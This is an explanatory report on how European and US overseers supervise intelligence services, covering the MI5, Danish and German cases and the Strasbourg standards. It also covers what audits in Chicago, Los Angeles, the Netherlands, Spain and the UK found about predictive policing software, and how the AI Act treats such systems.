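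Parliamentary committees question ministers and intelligence chiefs. Expert bodies, often led by judges or lawyers, inspect files and computer systems. Courts approve surveillance in advance or rule on complaints afterwards. *Surveillance by intelligence services* (2023), a survey by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, found that every EU country except Ireland and Malta had some parliamentary oversight, and 18 had a specialised expert body. The agency grouped the countries by who checks surveillance once it has begun.

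| Who checks | Countries in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Parliamentary committee | Estonia, Latvia, Romania, Slovakia, Spain; largely Poland |
| Expert body and parliamentary committee | Croatia, Czechia, Denmark, Greece, Lithuania; largely the Netherlands |
| Expert body, data protection authority and parliamentary committee | Luxembourg; largely Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Finland, France, Germany |
| Data protection authority and parliamentary committee | Hungary, Italy, Slovenia |
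| Expert body and a parliamentary committee that does not specialise in intelligence | Sweden; largely Cyprus and Portugal |
| No parliamentary oversight | Ireland, Malta |

Overseers' powers differ in ways the table does not show. Finland's Intelligence Ombudsman can order a service to stop unlawful surveillance and can suspend surveillance that a court has approved. Czech law had provided for an expert body since 2018, but it had not started work because its members had to meet so many conditions, such as holding top secret clearance and being over 40. Hungary's data protection authority, which found no breach in the Pegasus affair, can send its questions to the responsible minister and rely on the minister's answers. In *Hüttl v. Hungary* (2022), the European Court of Human Rights found that such limited powers violated the Convention.

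The EU's data protection reform weakened some overseers. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) found that Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Greece and Lithuania had used the laws implementing the reform to stop their data protection authorities from handling complaints about national security. Belgium and Lithuania gave the task to specialist bodies instead. The authorities in Cyprus and Sweden gained powers.

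### What the Strasbourg court requires

The European Court of Human Rights set out its main requirements for bulk interception on 25 May 2021, in *Big Brother Watch* and a Swedish case, *Centrum för rättvisa*. In bulk interception, a service collects large volumes of communications and then searches them with "selectors" such as email addresses. The Court accepted the practice on condition that safeguards cover it from beginning to end. The service must assess at each stage whether the measure is necessary and proportionate. An independent body must authorise the operation at the outset, and the operation must be subject to independent supervision while it runs and review afterwards.

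The Court also examines whether national law clearly defines:

- the grounds for bulk interception, and the circumstances in which a service may intercept a person's communications
- the procedures for authorising it and for selecting, examining and using the material
- the precautions for passing material to others
- the limits on how long a service may keep it, and when it must delete it
- the powers of the supervisor, and the procedure for review afterwards

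The Court faulted the United Kingdom because interception lacked independent authorisation, warrant applications did not describe the categories of selectors, and analysts could use selectors linked to a particular person without prior internal approval. Sweden had a court to authorise interception, but its law did not require the service to weigh people's privacy before sending material to a foreign partner. The Court also objected that the inspectorate supervising the service reviewed individual complaints about it, so it could end up judging its own work.

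Remedies are harder to get because people rarely know that a service has watched them. As FRA explains, the Court therefore looks at whether the state tells people afterwards or at least lets anyone who suspects surveillance complain without proof. In *Ekimdzhiev* (2022), a Bulgarian case, it criticised a parliamentary committee's lack of power to order the authorities to destroy data.

These standards are precise about procedure, and a government can meet most of them by passing a law. They do much less to ensure that an overseer learns what a service does in practice.

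### How an exchange between services escapes their overseers

Suppose service A intercepts messages, and its software flags a man whose contacts resemble those of known extremists. Service A sends his name to service B in the country where he lives, and service B starts watching him.

Overseer A can check whether service A lawfully collected the messages and passed on the name, but not what happens to the name across the border. Overseer B can check whether service B had grounds to act on the tip, but not how service A produced it. If the man is harmless, overseer A may never learn that the software was wrong, and overseer B may never learn that software chose him. *Legality in case of international intelligence cooperation* quotes an interview in which one overseer told FRA's researchers that overseers follow "one end of the string and the other end is not known".

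The two overseers could solve this by comparing what they know, but secrecy laws normally forbid them to share classified findings abroad. Another obstacle is the third-party rule, a convention that service B may not pass on information from service A without A's consent, even to B's own overseer. French law incorporates the rule by barring the country's oversight commission from demanding material that came from foreign services. The fear that partners would otherwise share less is a weaker argument when the information would go to a cleared official whose job is to check the service that already has it.

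Five overseers, from Belgium, Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway and Switzerland, tested how far they could cooperate within these rules. At about the same time, each investigated how its own country's services exchanged data on foreign terrorist fighters. They met regularly to compare methods but exchanged no classified information. In their joint statement, *Strengthening oversight of international data exchange between intelligence and security services* (2018), they reported that they could not even discuss matters that all of them knew, such as the content of agreements between their services. Some information that was public in one country was confidential in another.

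The five overseers did not claim that split supervision always leaves a gap. If oversight is thorough on both sides of the border, each half of the exchange has a competent supervisor. But an overseer cannot find out whether its counterpart is thorough, and some have no mandate to protect foreigners. Denmark's watchdog, for example, checked how the military intelligence service handled data on people in Denmark. If that service sent a Norwegian's data to a third country, the Danish watchdog had no mandate to examine the transfer, and Norway's watchdog could examine only Norway's own services.

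The five oversight bodies asked governments for a modest change that would let them discuss the agreements between the intelligence services they oversee, and perhaps share whatever those services had already shared with each other. They also wanted more computer expertise, because nobody can review every exchange individually.

The cooperation has since grown, but it still concerns methods more than cases. The British commissioner for investigatory powers welcomed the statement and offered to contribute, according to IPCO's *Strengthening oversight* (2018). British and Swedish overseers later joined what became the Intelligence Oversight Working Group. The legal obstacle extended beyond the five countries. The UN's privacy rapporteur, Joseph Cannataci, warned that some laws prevent overseers in different states even from consulting each other, according to Scoop's *States must bridge privacy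 gap in intelligence sharing* (2019).

Secrecy rules also restrict overseers at home. EOS-utvalget, the Norwegian oversight committee, explains in its annual report to parliament, *Årsmelding 2025* (2026), that whoever issued a piece of information decides whether it is classified. The committee therefore sends each service the passages about it before publishing the report.

### Britain: warnings that stayed inside MI5

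The United Kingdom has left the EU but is still a party to the European Convention on Human Rights. Its overseers include a commissioner who inspects the intelligence services and a tribunal that hears complaints against them. Both dealt with the case of MI5, the domestic security service, which had kept intercepted and bulk data for longer than the law allowed.

The commissioner learned of the problem from MI5 on 21 February 2019. He opened an investigation in March and concluded on 5 April that MI5 had held data unlawfully for a considerable time. MI5 had to change how it handled the data before he would approve more warrants. The campaign groups Liberty and Privacy International also brought a case before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which published its judgment in *Liberty and Privacy International v Security Service* (2023). The Tribunal can read classified documents, and it put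 part of its reasoning in a secret judgment.

The open judgment shows how long warnings had circulated inside MI5. On 18 November 2014 an internal minute noted that MI5 was keeping a vast amount of data it did not need. Eight days later the then commissioner inspected MI5 and concluded that it complied well with the law. The Tribunal did not find that MI5 had answered the commissioners improperly, because MI5 was not then aware of serious failings in the systems they had asked about. But by January 2016 an internal paper described "ungoverned spaces" in the system. In March 2017 managers were asked in another paper to endorse the system's accreditation, although MI5 could not assure outsiders that it was handling information lawfully.

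The Tribunal found serious failings from late 2014 onwards, and MI5 conceded that it should have told the commissioner in 2016. Ministers had also approved warrants without making proper enquiries when they had reason to make them. Yet the Tribunal refused to cancel the warrants or order MI5 to delete the data. It reasoned that MI5 had been entitled to collect the material and had kept only a small proportion for too long, that there was no evidence of harm to any individual, and that deletion would badly damage national security. It blamed no individual and awarded no compensation.

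Oversight worked once MI5 came forward in 2019, and the commissioner acted within weeks. The Tribunal saw the events of that year as proof that the system works, but the system had relied on MI5 to report, and for almost three years MI5 did not.

In a second British case, MI5 gave false evidence to courts. It said it had neither confirmed nor denied that a neo-Nazi accused of abusing his partner was its informant, but an MI5 officer had confirmed it to a BBC journalist. The Tribunal found that MI5 had misled three courts and that "systemic failures" had prevented a correction, according to ABC News' *UK intelligence watchdog raps MI5 for lying to courts* (2026), and the home secretary promised stronger oversight. In November 2026 the High Court decided that contempt proceedings would not be in the public interest, although prosecutors could still consider other offences if police found enough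 evidence. The Straits Times' *UK spy agency MI5 will not face contempt case for misleading evidence* (2026) also reports that MI5's director general apologised again. MI5 had settled the partner's claim and paid her compensation. The false evidence might not have been exposed if the officer had spoken to someone other than a journalist.

### Denmark: a watchdog and a commission disagree

In November 2019 one or more whistleblowers gave Denmark's intelligence watchdog a large amount of material about the military intelligence service, FE. The watchdog had not known about this material and had no way to obtain it. The Danish broadcaster DR later reported that the affair concerned FE's cooperation with the US National Security Agency in tapping cables.

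In August 2020 the watchdog, Tilsynet med Efterretningstjenesterne (2020), announced that FE had repeatedly withheld key information from it since 2014 and had misinformed it about how FE collected and shared data. It also described a culture in which managers tried to shelve matters of possible illegality, and said that FE had improperly handled information about a member of the watchdog's staff. The watchdog lacked the power to investigate some of these matters further, so it asked for an evaluation of whether it should be able to question FE employees as witnesses.

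The government suspended FE's head, Lars Findsen, and four other employees, and set up a commission of inquiry. The commission had the watchdog's material, obtained many more documents, and questioned witnesses. In December 2021 the FE Commission (2021) reported that it had found no basis for criticising the service or the suspended employees. It found no reason to believe that FE had generally collected and passed on Danes' data illegally, or that it had breached its duties towards the watchdog. The only fault it identified was one employee's unjustified remark to a colleague about the watchdog's staff member.

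The commission's conclusion deserves more weight on the facts, because it had wider access and heard from the people involved. But both full reports and the commission's terms of reference are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether the commission rejected the watchdog's facts or only disagreed about what the law required FE to disclose. If the disagreement was about the law, the watchdog may still lack information it needs.

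Prosecutors later brought criminal cases against Findsen and a former defence minister, then dropped them. A second commission is examining those cases and the suspensions. Its chair, Jens Hartig Danielsen, was a member of the first commission. The second commission's report is delayed, partly because central material is classified, and he now expects to deliver it by 30 June 2028, according to B.T.'s *Forsinkelse i FE-kommissionens undersøgelse kan trække ud til 2028* (2026). In September 2026 the government asked an expert council to study more secretive procedures for trials with classified evidence. Two law professors called this unnecessary and a possible threat to legal protections, according to Politiken's *Regeringen vil indføre hemmelige retssager efter nederlag i FE-sag* (2026).

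The affair has nevertheless led to reform. Institut for Menneskerettigheder, Denmark's human rights institute, doubted in *Tilsyn med efterretningstjenester* (2022) that the existing oversight met the country's obligations. In 2024 political parties agreed to let the watchdog check the legality of the domestic security service's operations after the event, and planned to extend the stronger oversight to FE (Justitsministeriet, *Aftale om styrkelse af tilsynet med efterretningstjenesterne*, 2024). A later draft bill, *Forslag til Lov om ændring af lov om Forsvarets Efterretningstjeneste (FE)*, would require FE to get permission from an intelligence board before any bulk collection. *Høringssvar vedr. ændring af lov om Forsvarets Efterretningstjeneste (FE)* (2025), by the digital rights association IT-Politisk Forening, connects the bill with the two Strasbourg judgments of 2021.

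### Germany, the Netherlands and France: overseers who can stop surveillance

#### Germany's control council

Foreign journalists and Reporters Without Borders challenged the law under which Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, intercepted communications between foreigners abroad. They did not have to prove that the BND had read their messages, because the Federal Constitutional Court reviewed the law itself. In May 2020 the Court held that the constitution protects foreigners abroad against German surveillance, and that the law was unconstitutional. It gave parliament until the end of 2021 to replace the law.

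The Court required continuous oversight by both a court-like body whose decisions bind the BND and an administrative body that can check the whole process on its own initiative. It also required the government to arrange its agreements with foreign services so that they no longer treat the German overseer as a third party under the third-party rule. A German court cannot force a foreign service to accept this, but the BND can hardly cite the rule as a reason to deny its own overseer access.

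The resulting Independent Control Council approves bulk surveillance in advance and checks it afterwards. Its six judicial members come from Germany's highest civil and administrative courts and serve for 12 years, FRA reports. The reform also let the parliamentary panel request information from the other oversight bodies. But it reduced transparency by limiting what the federal data protection commissioner can tell the public about the BND.

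#### The Dutch division of work

The Netherlands separates approval from inspection. Since 2018 the Investigatory Powers Commission (TIB) has reviewed ministers' permissions for the most intrusive methods, and surveillance cannot go ahead if the commission finds a permission unlawful. A second body, the CTIVD, checks what the intelligence services do afterwards.

The 2017 law that created the TIB also gave the CTIVD binding powers over complaints. In 2022 the digital rights group Bits of Freedom complained that the services had kept bulk datasets for too long, and the CTIVD ordered them to destroy five. The British tribunal considered a similar fault but left the data in place. The Dutch order concerned identifiable datasets, whereas the British judges faced years of warrants and feared that nobody could reliably separate the unlawful material.

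The Dutch services complained that prior approval was too slow for operations against foreign hackers, who change computers quickly. A temporary law that took effect in 2024 moved some of the checks on such operations from the TIB to the CTIVD, which can halt an operation while it is running. The services can appeal to the country's highest administrative court. The change makes the CTIVD's access to live operations more important, because fewer of them pass an independent check beforehand.

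#### France's algorithms

Since 2015, French intelligence services have been able to run algorithms on communications data, such as who contacted whom and when, to detect signs of terrorism. The first algorithm started in 2017, and three were running by 2020. Parliament made the power permanent in 2021 and extended it to foreign interference in 2024.

Before the prime minister authorises an algorithm, the oversight commission, the CNCTR, gives an opinion on its design and detection criteria. The algorithm then searches the data without identifying anyone. If it flags a possible threat, the service needs a further authorisation, again after the commission's opinion, to identify the person. The algorithm's first authorisation lasts two months, and any request to renew it must state how many people or devices the algorithm flagged and assess how relevant those results were.

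By law the commission has permanent and direct access to the algorithms and the data they produce, and the services must tell it about every change. Since 2021, if the prime minister wants to overrule one of its negative opinions on surveillance, the commission must immediately refer the case to the Council of State, whose decision is final.

This is the closest parallel in intelligence oversight to the supervision of police AI, and it provides for stronger inspection than most of the AI Act does. The public learns how many algorithms exist, but not what they look for or how often they are wrong. Few people use the complaints route. In 2021 the commission received 48 complaints, and the Council of State's specialised chamber received eight applications.

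### The United States: a board without a quorum

The US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board has five members from both main parties. It reviews counter-terrorism programmes and can see classified information, but it cannot order an agency to do anything. In January 2014, after Edward Snowden's disclosures, it concluded that the bulk collection of Americans' phone records lacked a sound legal basis. It also knew of no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counter-terrorism investigation. Congress ended the programme the following year, so an advisory body can be effective if legislators are willing to act.

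In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the board's three Democratic members. That left one member, and the board needs three to make decisions. In May a federal judge ruled two of the dismissals unlawful, but an appeals court suspended the ruling in July. The board still had its inspection powers in law, but it could not open new investigations.

The dismissals matter in Europe because the European Commission relied partly on the board when it decided in 2023 that companies could transfer personal data to certified US firms. The EU's General Court upheld that decision in September 2025, but judged the situation as it stood in 2023.

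EU law would not allow a government to dismiss a data protection authority in this way, as the Court of Justice ruled in the Hungarian case. EU law does not give the same protection to an overseer that deals only with national security. That overseer's independence depends on its country's constitution and statutes, and on the European Convention.

### How far the comparison with police AI holds

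Like intelligence overseers, police supervisors depend on the body they supervise and learn about a system mostly from the force's own consultations, assessments and logs. In the British and Danish cases, the overseers inspected for years and received policies, briefings and answers to their questions, but the most revealing documents were board papers and material that a whistleblower had. A data protection authority that wants to know whether face-matching software works should ask for internal audits, risk registers and officers' complaints as well as the official impact assessment. It also needs a safe way for employees to report problems.

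Police work often ends in a trial, where a defendant can question how detectives came to suspect them, while intelligence work seldom does. This is the clearest difference between the two, but it is smaller for AI than for policing in general, because much police AI only directs officers' attention. A face match that prosecutors rely on may come before a judge, but a false lead that detectives drop, or a score that sends a patrol to someone's home, usually does not. Supervision of such systems is more like intelligence oversight than like the checks on ordinary evidence.

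Another difference is that data protection authorities must have binding corrective powers over the police, while many intelligence overseers can only make recommendations. A police force that disputes an order must normally challenge it in a court that gives public reasons. The five overseers wrote in 2018 that services usually follow their recommendations, and that the Norwegian committee could not order a service to delete data. A dispute like the Danish one, in which two secret reports conflicted, would be easier to settle if it concerned a police force, since a court could rule on what the force had to disclose.

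Police supervisors could also copy some of the stronger practices. The French commission sees each algorithm before it starts and receives its results whenever the services want to renew it. The AI Act gives no supervisor an equivalent regular check on a program that scores suspects for reoffending. Such a check would be easier in policing than in intelligence, because many results concern known suspects and inspectors can compare a prediction with what later happened.

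## What audits of predictive policing found, and what followed

A police forecast is hard to check once officers act on it. If a patrol visits a street and nobody breaks in, the software may have been wrong, or the patrol may have scared off the burglar. An auditor who does not know where officers went cannot tell which. Auditors have nevertheless examined predictive policing in the Netherlands, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States. The American audits matter for Europe because the methods are similar and some auditors saw more of the police's files.

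### How software computes a forecast

Dutch police used a place-based program, the Crime Anticipation System (CAS), from October 2015 to December 2025. According to the Algorithm Register's *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)*, the government's public entry on the program, it divided each police team's area into squares of 125 by 125 metres. For each square it counted the incidents of one type of crime in and around the square over 12 weeks, and the known suspects of that type of crime who lived nearby. A statistical method called logistic regression turned the counts into a probability. In simplified form:

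probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × incidents + c × suspects))

The weights a, b and c come from past data and reflect how closely each count was associated with later crime. If a is −4, b is 0.5 and c is 0.3, a square with no incidents and no suspects has a probability of about 2%, and one with four incidents and two suspects has a probability of about 20%. Police teams saw a map of the squares and times with the highest risk.

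Person-based systems score people instead of squares on a map. A model that Chicago police used drew on a person's age at their latest arrest, their arrests for violence and weapons, and how often they had been shot or assaulted. In Los Angeles, an analyst could work out the score by hand. Under the original rules, a person got five points each for gang membership, being on parole or probation, an earlier arrest with a handgun, and a violent crime on their record, plus one point for every "quality police contact" in the past two years.

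### How police records feed the next forecast

Police record more crime where they patrol more, and those records shape the next forecast. Suppose neighbourhoods A and B each have 100 offences a month, of which residents report 30. Police have ten patrols, and each discovers three more offences a month. In the first month they happen to send six patrols to A and four to B. After that, they send all ten to wherever they recorded more crime the month before.

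| Month | Patrols in A | Patrols in B | Recorded in A | Recorded in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 48 | 42 |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| 3 | 10 | 0 | 60 | 30 |

By the second month, A appears to have twice as much crime as B, although only their patrols differ. Police no longer visit B, so they never collect the records that would correct the mistake.

The strength of the effect depends on the design. If police divided the patrols in proportion to recorded crime, the gap would shrink each month, because residents report equally in both places. If the forecast used only residents' reports, both neighbourhoods would score 30 and the loop would disappear.

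The Dutch police tried this second approach. As justice minister, Yeşilgöz-Zegerius told parliament that CAS relied mainly on what citizens reported, not on what officers found themselves, but that the police were still checking whether the two had become mixed (*Antwoorden Kamervragen over het artikel 'Rekenkamer waarschuwt voor mogelijke 'vooringenomenheid bij politie-algoritmes'*, 2022). Her answer is harder to accept for drug dealing, one of the offences CAS could forecast, because it seldom has a victim who reports it. The count of known suspects could also bring back the loop, since the police decide whom to treat as a suspect.

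Citizens' reports are also biased. Americans reported fewer than half of violent and property crimes to the police in 2022, according to figures in The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023). An earlier US survey found that Black, Latino and lower-income victims were more likely to report crimes than white and wealthier victims. A forecast based only on reports could therefore still send extra patrols to poorer areas.

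### Auditors who could see the police's files

In 2012, Chicago police began scoring people on how likely they were to be the victim or the offender in a shooting during the next 18 months. Researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology built the models, and the police contracted RAND, a research organisation, to evaluate them. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) studied the 2013 pilot, in which the police listed 426 people as being at the highest risk. The study compared those on the list with similar people who were not, and also looked at homicide trends across the city.

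People on the list were no more or less likely to become victims of a shooting, but they were more likely to be arrested for one. The list may have identified future offenders, or detectives may have looked there first for suspects. Commanders had also received little practical direction on what to do with the names.

When RAND published its evaluation of the first version of the Chicago police's predictive risk model, the police announced that they were already using the fifth. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) reported that nobody had evaluated versions two to five. The model scored everyone whom police had arrested at least once in four years, a total of 399,412 people by July 2018. It left out shooting victims whom police had never arrested.

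The inspector general's staff could read internal dashboards, arrest reports and training material, and they interviewed officers and the model's developers. They found that:

- The police had not updated the scores between August 2016 and January 2019.
- The model counted arrests that never led to a conviction, and people whom the police warned because of their score could face harsher charges at their next arrest.
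- One district commander estimated that about 95% of people with a score were gang members or associates, but the police's own data put confirmed gang members at 16%.
- Senior staff said that no outside agency could see the scores, when in fact the sheriff's office had access and prosecutors and the mayor's office sometimes received them.

The police told the inspector general in August 2019 that they would end the programme, and they ended it on 1 November. Their federal funding had run out a month earlier, and they had no copy of the university's model. The advisory came out in January 2020, after the programme had ended, so it recommended deleting the scores, telling other agencies and designing any successor better.

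In August 2018, the Los Angeles Police Commission, a civilian board that oversees the police department, ordered its inspector general to review the department's data-driven programmes after civil liberties groups criticised them at a public meeting. The Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019) covers two of them in detail, a list of "chronic offenders" and PredPol, a place-based programme.

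Of the 637 people on the list, 112 had zero points. Two of the eight police areas inspectors visited did not use the points system at all. Among people with a detailed score, 44% had one violent-crime arrest or none, although the programme existed to find violent offenders. Latino people made up 53% of the active list and Black people 31%, close to their shares of violent-crime arrests. This comparison cannot show whether the police arrest some groups too often, because arrests are its baseline.

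PredPol used ten years of data on the type, place and time of crimes to mark small areas on a map where it predicted crime in the next 12 hours. The inspectors tried to check whether vehicle crime fell where officers spent more time, but the police's two systems for recording that time gave conflicting figures. For one area, the first system recorded 3,877 hours in a year and the second 901. For another, the figures were 9 and 373. The location with the most visits contained a police building, so parking there could count as a visit. About three-quarters of visits lasted less than a minute. The inspector general declined to draw firm conclusions about whether PredPol reduced crime.

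A field trial in Los Angeles provides better evidence in PredPol's favour because it had a comparison group, which the inspector general's data lacked. Mohler et al. (2015) found that the software's forecasts captured 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as a professional analyst's, and that patrols based on them reduced crime by an average of 7.4%. Some of the researchers were founders of the company. A follow-up study found no significant change in the share of arrested people who belonged to minorities.

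The Los Angeles police dropped the chronic offender list in 2019. Seven months after the review, they announced changes to PredPol, the Los Angeles Times (2019) reported. They stopped using PredPol in April 2020. In a memo quoted by BuzzFeed News, the police chief attributed the decision to the city's finances during the COVID-19 pandemic, not to the criticism. The inspector general had recorded a year earlier that the company provided the software free of charge, so the saving may have come from not signing a new contract.

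### The Dutch audit and the argument over it

The Netherlands was the first country to use predictive policing nationwide, according to the academic article *Predictive policing*. Its Crime Anticipation System (CAS) was one of six algorithms that failed in the Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022). The other three passed. The Court, the state's independent auditor, chose the algorithms based on risk, so the results do not represent government software as a whole.

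The auditors had access to the models themselves. The full Dutch report, the Algemene Rekenkamer's *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022), found that the police had not checked CAS for bias or assessed its impact on privacy. The police had also collected more data than they needed, including nationality, although CAS did not use nationality in its calculations. The auditors warned that the forecasts were likely to be skewed if the police had watched some neighbourhoods more closely in the past.

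The state secretary for digitalisation asked officials in each ministry whether it was responsible to keep using the six algorithms until they were fixed, and their answers satisfied her. Some organisations rejected the findings in part or in full. The Court called the police's reply worrying and suggested that the responsible minister ask the police to deal with the risks.

Yeşilgöz-Zegerius agreed with the police that the auditors had tested CAS against the wrong law. They had used the General Data Protection Regulation, but the Dutch act on police data governs the system. She was right about that, but she also said that nobody could predict whether the correct law would have led to a different result. The police argued that CAS did not need a privacy assessment because it was not a new technology and its results did not identify anyone. The first reason is weak, since ten years of use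 without an assessment does not make a system safe. The police began an impact assessment anyway, and had asked the data protection authority to write separate criteria for them.

At the time, 160 local teams were using CAS to forecast home burglaries and 71 to forecast nuisance by young people. The police phased it out from December 2025, three and a half years after the audit. Parliament asked for an explanation after the newspaper NRC reported that the police had done this quietly. Justice minister Van Weel (2026) answered in *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen* that CAS had helped several teams, but that its exact operational value was unclear. A police review of the legal, technical and ethical quality of their algorithms had concluded that repairing CAS would take more effort than it was worth. He said the police had received concerns about discrimination but no sign that it had occurred.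 The Court's 2022 audit had raised two of the same matters, bias and privacy, so it probably contributed to the decision, although the minister credited the police's own review.

Dutch person-based systems have had similar problems. Privacy-Web's *Politie stopt met algoritme* reports that the police abandoned a score that predicted who would use violence. The criminologist Marc Schuilenburg had criticised the score's documentation for not properly explaining the data, the weights or the checks for bias. The risk factors were ten years old, and he found no sign that anyone had reviewed them since.

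In February 2026, government inspectors reported errors in the software that the probation service uses to estimate the risk of reoffending. The most serious error was that the software underestimated this risk, according to DutchNews.nl (2026). The official who answered for the system on television could not rule out that the errors had led to people leaving prison too early or receiving longer sentences, but thought this very unlikely. Researchers had warned the justice ministry in 2020 that the software's use of postcodes could lead to indirect ethnic profiling.

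In the Netherlands Court of Audit's survey *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes* (2024), the police reported 23 AI systems, more than any other organisation. Only 5% of all the systems in the survey were in the public register, so most Dutch government AI is still hard for outsiders to find.

### Auditors who had to work from outside

The Markup, an American news organisation, tested PredPol after the company renamed itself Geolitica. In 2021 its journalists had found forecasts for dozens of police forces on an unprotected server, linked from a page on the Los Angeles police website. To judge the forecasts, they also needed to know where officers had gone. Of the 38 police departments they asked, only Plainfield, New Jersey, supplied enough data, according to *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023).

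The journalists took 23,631 forecasts from 2018 for places that officers had not visited and compared them with crime reports. They counted a forecast as correct if someone reported the predicted type of crime there during the shift it covered, which lasted just over 11 hours. Fewer than 100 forecasts (under 0.5%) were correct. Among burglary forecasts, 0.1% were correct.

The low success rate was partly inevitable, because the software made about 80 forecasts a day for a town that never recorded more than 22 crimes of any type in one day. Even if each of those crimes had matched a different forecast, nearly three-quarters of the forecasts would have been wrong. A fairer test would compare the forecasts with those of an analyst or a simple map of past crimes, as the 2015 trial did. The Markup's result still shows that an officer sent to one of these places would almost never have found the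 predicted crime there.

Geolitica did not answer requests for comment and closed at the end of 2023. The Plainfield police had already dropped the software. A captain there said they had hardly used it, if at all, and that the money might have been better spent on a mentoring programme for children.

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate whether a woman who reports abuse by a partner faces further violence. A questionnaire produces a risk level, which determines how much protection she gets. Eticas, an organisation in Barcelona that audits algorithms, offered the interior ministry a confidential audit but did not get access to the data. In 2022 it instead published an external audit with the Ana Bella Foundation, which supports survivors of abuse. The auditors used public statistics, court records on women whose partners had killed them, and interviews with 31 women who had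 gone through the process.

Eticas reported that officers kept the automatic risk level in about 95% of cases, although the rules allowed them to raise it. This matters for every system that relies on a human to correct it. The figure does not show that the officers were wrong in those cases, and Eticas lacked the ministry data it needed to measure how often the score was too low. In 2025 the ministry introduced a new version without the lowest risk level. By then the press had also reported on women who had died after receiving low scores, so the audit was at most one of several influences.

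*Automated Racism*, published by Amnesty International UK in February 2025, found that almost three-quarters of UK police forces were trying to predict crime. At least 33 forces had used such systems, 32 of them to predict where crime would happen, according to Prolific North's *Amnesty accuses Greater Manchester Police of “supercharging racism” with tech*. Amnesty relied largely on freedom of information requests, which are good evidence of how widely police use the software but weaker evidence for its claim that the systems are "supercharging racism", because Amnesty could not test the forecasts. More than 19,000 people supported its call for a ban. The government has not imposed one, and in August 2025 it announced plans for a new AI crime map.

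A public register would have spared Amnesty much of this work. Britain has a standard for publishing records of public-sector algorithms. It has been compulsory for central government departments since December 2024, but police forces do not have to follow it. Forces had published only two records as of 2025, according to *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues, 2026).

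They also brought together 30 police officers, community representatives and academics to judge 13 uses of AI. Every group that rated the profiling of individuals called it unacceptable. The groups that rated crime maps of places would have allowed them with rigorous checks. The participants do not represent the public, because they came mainly from the network of one police anti-racism programme, but half of them were police.

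### What the AI Act bans

The AI Act also treats predictions about people and places differently. Article 5(1)(d) bans predicting whether a person will offend based solely on profiling or personality traits. According to Recital 42, this is because the presumption of innocence requires judging people by what they have done, not by characteristics such as nationality, home address, number of children or debts.

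Having an officer approve every score would not make a banned system legal. As with the reoffending score for young detainees, the human assessment that the software supports must already be based on verifiable facts linked to a crime.

The examples above fall on different sides of the line, some more clearly than others.

| System | Likely position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| CAS and PredPol, which score places | Not banned and not high-risk |
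| Dutch reoffending scores for convicted people | Lawful, but high-risk |
| VioGén, which estimates the risk to a victim | Lawful, but high-risk |
| Chicago's score for everyone arrested | Probably banned, but open to argument |
| Los Angeles' points list | Possibly not an AI system at all |

Chicago's score predicted involvement in future shootings for hundreds of thousands of people, including some whom courts had acquitted. It did not help anyone assess a particular crime, although the police could have argued that arrests are verifiable facts. The Los Angeles list raises a different problem. The Act covers only systems that infer their outputs, and an analyst can add up fixed points without such a system, so a police force could escape the ban by using a cruder method.

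The Commission's guidelines say that the ban generally does not cover forecasts about places, but that police cannot use a place forecast as a disguised score for a person. Software that rates a man as dangerous because he lives in a high-risk area is profiling him. The ban does not apply if officers stop him more often only because they patrol his street more, though he can still challenge an unlawful stop under national law.

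### Germany's Constitutional Court and the Palantir platforms

Courts can rule on police software without testing it. In February 2023 the German Constitutional Court decided complaints against police laws in Hesse and Hamburg. GFF, the group now suing over Frankfurt's cameras, had organised the complaints. Both laws let police merge and analyse their stored data automatically to prevent crime. Police in Hesse already did this thousands of times a year with HessenDATA.

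The Court accepted that such analysis can be lawful. But it held that merging data can reveal things about a person that no single record shows, so it intrudes on privacy more than the original collection did. The seriousness of the intrusion depends on which data police may include and which methods they may use. Police files also cover witnesses and victims, and a self-learning program may find patterns that nobody can trace. The broader the data and methods a law permits, the more specific the threat must be before police may use the analysis. Legislators can set a lower threshold only if they limit the data and the methods.

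The laws in Hesse and Hamburg set neither tight limits nor a high enough threshold. The Court struck down Hamburg's law, which police had not yet used. It let Hesse's law stay in force under restrictions until the end of September 2023. Hesse amended the law before then, and its police kept the platform.

The ruling did not settle how strict the limits must be, and disputes continued in individual states. GFF challenged Hesse's amended law and laws in North Rhine-Westphalia and Bavaria. In 2025, Baden-Württemberg's police signed a contract with Palantir worth about €25 million before the state had a law allowing them to use the software. The state parliament passed one that November. The federal bill on automated analysis would raise the same question for the federal police.

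Bavaria also had a research institute examine the source code, and in 2023 the institute reported finding no hidden way for data to leave the system. That answers a concern about an American supplier, which the Court had also raised in general terms. The finding does not show whether the connections the software draws between people are accurate, and none of the German court cases has tested that either.

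### Who found the problems and who could act on them

| Place | Who exposed the problem | Who could order a change | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | RAND; city inspector general | Police leaders and the city | Police ended the scores when funding ran out |
| Los Angeles | Civil liberties groups; inspector general | Police Commission | Police dropped the list, then PredPol |
| Plainfield | Journalists | Police leaders | Police had already stopped |
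| Netherlands | Court of Audit | Police, justice minister, data protection authority | Police ended CAS after their own review |
| Spain | Eticas | Interior ministry, data protection authority | Ministry revised the system |
| United Kingdom | Amnesty | Police leaders, information commissioner, parliament | No ban |
| Hesse | GFF and other complainants | Constitutional Court | State changed the law and police kept the software |

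Data protection authorities had formal responsibility in the European cases, but they hardly appear in the published accounts. They may have acted out of public view. Bavaria's commissioner did object publicly when police there tested their platform with real personal data. Most of the bodies that drew attention to the problems had no power to order changes. The Netherlands Court of Audit could examine the model itself, but it had to rely on a minister to act on its findings, and the minister defended the police.

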